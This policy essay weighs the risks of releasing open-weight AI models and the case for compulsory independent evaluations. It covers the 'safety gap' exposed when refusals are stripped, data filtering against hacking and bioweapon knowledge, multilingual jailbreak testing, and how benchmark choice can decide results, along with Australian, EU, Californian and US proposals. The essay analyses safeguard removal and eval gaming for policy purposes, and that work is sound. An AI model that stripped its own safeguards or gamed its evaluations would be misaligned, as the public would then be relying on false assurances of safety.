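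Releasing a model's weights is permanent. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and restore it with a new filter. Moonshot or Meta can publish an improved version of an open model, but the old copies keep working. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year later, the developer can't reach the people who have copies.

A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore ask what the model can do without any safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. In the two model families they tested, the gap widened as models grew. Removing refusals exposes more dangerous capability in a strong model than in a weak one. This fits the persona paper's warning about capability better than that paper's own evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4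 did.

### Replies from the side of openness

The argument so far covers only the drawbacks of open release, so it doesn't show that open release is a mistake. Dombrowski and colleagues, who worry about misuse, begin by crediting open models with "huge benefits in innovation, personalization, privacy, and democratization". The layers that protect hosted models make some of these benefits more valuable. A law firm or clinic that cannot let an outside company keep its prompts for 30 days has a good reason to run a model on its own machines. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June would have kept a downloaded model. Because downloaded models can't be recalled, a bad release can't be undone, but users are also protected from a government order or a company's change of mind.

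Defenders of openness also ask for proof that a model helps people do more than they already could with search engines, existing software and available open models. Anthropic used the same reasoning about its own hosted model when it pointed out that Kimi K2.7 could match the Amazon result.

How much an open model adds depends on what else is available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

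Open releases can still add risk despite this short gap, because criminals can't freely use the better models. Anthropic concludes in its system card that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the filters pass such requests to that older model. An open model several months behind Mythos could still be the strongest hacking tool available to someone who would fail an identity check. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore increase how much an unguarded open model adds to an attacker's abilities. The demand for proof is reasonable, but open models have to be compared with tools an attacker can really use.

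The most promising technical response is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that stripping a model's refusals exposes less. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model. Breaking into software uses much the same skills as writing and debugging it, so a developer probably can't remove hacking ability without damaging coding ability. Someone with a copy of the model could also train it on hacking material afterwards, and the 81% score doesn't show how much of the lost skill that would restore.

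This approach may suit biology better, because the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for fairly small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the persona modulation study, has since worked on making open models safer to release.

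Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for a tiered approach, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems and perhaps, in future, some weights available only to verified users. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would make it a hard case under such a scheme, because its developer made a real effort to reduce the danger and the model is still more than twice as good at the test as the one it replaced. A fair assessment would need to take place before the weights are released and include a copy tested after the testers had removed its refusals and tried to restore its hacking skills.

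## Should outside testing be compulsory, and who should answer for failures?

AI developers can usually refuse an outside assessment of a model, or choose who does it and how much the assessors see. In his October 2024 talk, Pour said that evals "are still voluntary, and that's a big issue". His case for a requirement rests on incentives, presumably because testing competes with product work for engineers and computing power inside a company, and a voluntary test is the first thing to slip when a launch date is close.

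He spent only a few sentences on this and left most of the design open. He didn't say which models the rule should cover, which tests it should require, whether they should come before release, or what should happen to a model that does badly. Evals would be mandatory "on some level" under a law that made companies file an annual report on their own tests, and also under one that kept every new model off the market until a government laboratory had approved it. Almost all the disagreement about compulsory testing is over options between those two.

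### What makes an eval worth requiring

Pour said a good eval measures something consequential, so that a bad result would change what people believe about a risk. He complained that many evals fail this test, because when they flag a problem, everyone agrees that it shows nothing important. A good eval also measures what it claims to measure, which researchers call construct validity. His example was the human baseline trial needed to measure uplift.

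Some invented numbers show how such a trial works. Suppose a tester recruits 40 people with basic computing skills and gives each a day to break into a practice network. Half may use a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. The other half may use the same things plus the new model. Six of the first 20 succeed and 11 of the second 20, so

uplift = 55% − 30% = 25 percentage points

With groups this small, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +55 points, so the model may have made no difference. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 38 points, and the tester could be confident that the model helped.

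The choice of comparison matters as much as the sample size. If the first group could also use last year's best open-weight model and half of them succeeded, the new model's uplift would be only five percentage points. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and its baseline goes out of date whenever someone releases a better free tool. A company under a vague duty to "evaluate" would be tempted to submit a raw test score instead.

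Pour said much of the remaining work is plain software engineering, such as starting virtual machines and clearing their state for every run. If a tester doesn't clear the state, files left over from one attempt can reveal the answer in the next.

### What Australia did

Two months before the talk, on 16 August 2024, Pour gave evidence to the Australian Senate's committee on adopting AI. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a campaign press release from Australians for AI Safety, quotes him as saying that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that Australia should urgently create an AI Safety Institute. He also predicted that an institute would help build "a powerful new export industry". He does not mention compulsory testing in the quoted statement. Good Ancestors, whose chief executive Greg Sadler testified alongside him, wanted the institute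 to evaluate advanced systems, drive safety research and work with its counterparts abroad.

In the committee's November report, Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the majority instead recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The law would list general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk and hold their developers to stricter standards of testing, transparency and accountability. The government proposals behind this recommendation made developers and the companies that deploy AI responsible for testing, so a firm could apparently have used its own staff.

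The committee made 13 recommendations, none of them for a safety institute. The independent senator David Pocock (2024) asked for one in his additional comments, along with funding in the next budget and a bill on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. The Coalition members were more wary of new law. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that such an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity". They also called the government's inaction on AI a disgrace.

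The Australian Government announced an institute on 25 November 2025 (MLex, 2025). In its response to the committee the following April, it said that "established laws remain the foundation" of its approach. It gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years to monitor and test frontier models and to advise ministers and regulators, and said the institute "will not be a regulator". Australia therefore has the body Pour asked the senators for, but no general law requiring the testing he called for in October. Pour probably played only a small part in this, since others were also asking for an institute and the committee's chapter on regulation cites Sadler on the subject, not Pour.

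In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said that Australia's AI Safety Institute was testing frontier models within its first month. He also said, "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification". The comparison works against his policy, because an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, whereas the institute works with frontier labs under memorandums of understanding and cannot stop a release. Charlton defends the policy by arguing that existing regulators already know their sectors and can apply rules faster than a new regime could. That is convincing for a medical device with AI inside it, but much less so for a general model's ability to write malware, which falls under no particular sector.

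The question is open again in Canberra, where in August 2026 the opposition politicians Hastie, Duniam and Violi welcomed the government's backing for a new parliamentary inquiry (*Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Joint testing, and the weak science of evals

Harmony has helped with outside evaluations that governments ran. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published three joint exercises. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Harmony among five organisations that lent expertise to two of them. One, described in the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested safeguards in different languages. The other, described in its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across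 domains* (2025), tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The department doesn't specify who did what, but Harmony probably worked on the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, because it has advertised its cybersecurity work for the network.

Singapore led the language exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories they tested. They call the findings indicative because most came from a single run, few people checked the answers in each language, and the AI model that graded responses still needed human oversight.

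The agent exercise reveals more about evals themselves. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two open models. They used the Cybench benchmark, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks that turned out to be much easier. The testers ran each task ten times, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the success rate.

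The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and making the output more random hurt only one of the two models. The testers doubled that model's text limit because it had run out on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it then solved hardly any more.

The most serious objection to Pour's proposal is that if a law requires a hacking test but lets the developer choose the benchmark, the developer can largely determine the result. Pour's own remarks in the same talk partly support this objection. He called the science of evals "really weak" and said researchers lacked a principled way to decide which risks to measure and couldn't say how well they had covered them. A certificate based on such tests could reassure the public without making anyone safer.

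The best reply is that a law can require testing without setting an official pass mark or awarding certificates. A successful attack is solid evidence of a fault even while the science is weak. The law could require developers to give qualified outsiders access, let them attack the model, and publish the methods and the failures. This fits with Pour's criticism of people who do nothing because they can't do the "gold plated version". But while this reply supports compulsory testing as a way to find faults, it gives little support to a licence that depends on passing.

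The joint exercises were also easier to arrange than a test of a new commercial model would be. Both hacking targets had open weights, so no developer had to agree, and the reports omit which model got which score. Seah and colleagues say they aimed to improve methods. The exercises show that governments and small firms can do competent technical work together, but they put no pressure on any developer.

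### Who pays the testers, and who can shut them out

In 2024, Harmony's clients included two leading AI labs. A tester that depends on labs for work has a reason to be lenient with them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and findings, and publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, funding and access to models. They must also be able to repeat their tests and continue testing over time. The paper cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them.

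Adan and colleagues examined the network's three joint exercises and twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa to see how often evaluators meet the standard. Evaluators never had more than partial independence when they designed a test but others controlled the resources for running it. The work was uneven even among cooperating governments. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in it.

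By this standard, a mandate that let each company hire its own tester would be poor. The remedy is for developers to fund the testing without choosing the testers. They could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the testers and guarantee them access and the right to publish. Only a compulsory scheme can do this reliably, because a developer in a voluntary scheme can drop a tester who finds too many problems. Public funding alone doesn't solve the problem. The UK institute doesn't depend on any lab for income, yet Anthropic reportedly left it out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which is better evidence for Pour's position than anything in his talk.

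Pour's commercial interest in a mandate is easier to deal with. The argument about incentives doesn't rest on his word, and people with nothing to sell have also wanted mandatory testing. In a University of Queensland survey cited by the Parliament of Australia, mandatory audits before release were the public's second most popular priority for AI policy. His interest does matter for the details, because a firm that sells evals would gain most from a rule requiring developers to use private testers of their choice. That version deserves the most suspicion, though Pour has not asked for it or any other specific version.

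### Testing, disclosure and liability

A duty to test requires a developer to look for problems, while a duty to disclose requires it to tell a regulator or the public what it found. Legal liability makes it pay when someone gets hurt. Pour has called for a duty to test. His talk does not mention publishing results or compensating victims, so he has no known position on who should answer for failures beyond wanting the tests done.

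Requirements to test, disclose results and accept liability are each weak without the others. A company that must test but need not disclose can keep a bad result private and release the model anyway. If it faces liability but doesn't have to test, its lawyers may prefer that it not test thoroughly, since a written finding would prove that the company knew about the problem. And a company that only has to disclose can truthfully report that it did very little testing.

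The EU already has something close to mandatory evals "on some level". Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to reduce the serious risks they find, and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act itself does not require outside testers, but the accompanying code of practice asks companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they do not compensate anyone who was harmed.

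California has concentrated on disclosure. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The embarrassment may encourage some developers to use outside evaluators, but Pour was asking for a stronger incentive.

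Bills before the US Congress would go well beyond both. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which is law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. That would settle two questions Pour left open, because models would be tested before release and those that failed would stay off the market. Of the three designs, it is also the most exposed to the weakness of the science, because an official who has to approve a model needs a test whose good results are real evidence of safety, and for many risks no such test exists yet.

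The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on developers for their fees, though they could grow too close to a company's staff after working beside them for years. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This suits cases where an agent damages a stranger's computer while doing an innocent job. It is harder to apply to a jailbreak, because the user deliberately got the model to do harm and the developer had trained it to refuse. Making developers pay for everything a determined criminal extracts would treat those with imperfect safeguards the same as those with none. A fairer rule would base liability on whether the developer knew of the weakness, or would have found it with reasonable testing, and on what it did next. Test records would then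 be central evidence, which is one reason to make testing and disclosure compulsory before relying on liability.

A testing law could also set out in advance how serious a finding must be to justify a step like the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, and what the developer would have to fix for it to be lifted. Developers would then have less reason to fear honest testers.

### The cost of complying

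Opponents of compulsory testing also argue that it would protect the largest companies from competition, because smaller rivals can't afford it. McGrath and Reynolds stressed the burden on business in general. The Senate majority answered that "the firms with the resources to develop these models" can afford to comply.

That answer is convincing for companies training frontier models, because a baseline trial with 200 participants costs little compared with training such a model. But the majority's recommendation would have covered all general-purpose models, including those built by universities and small start-ups, which are often far less capable and dangerous. The answer works only if the law sets a threshold, as the EU's and California's do, and the threshold is revised regularly. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. A small firm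 that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model for hacking could fall well below a threshold based on it.
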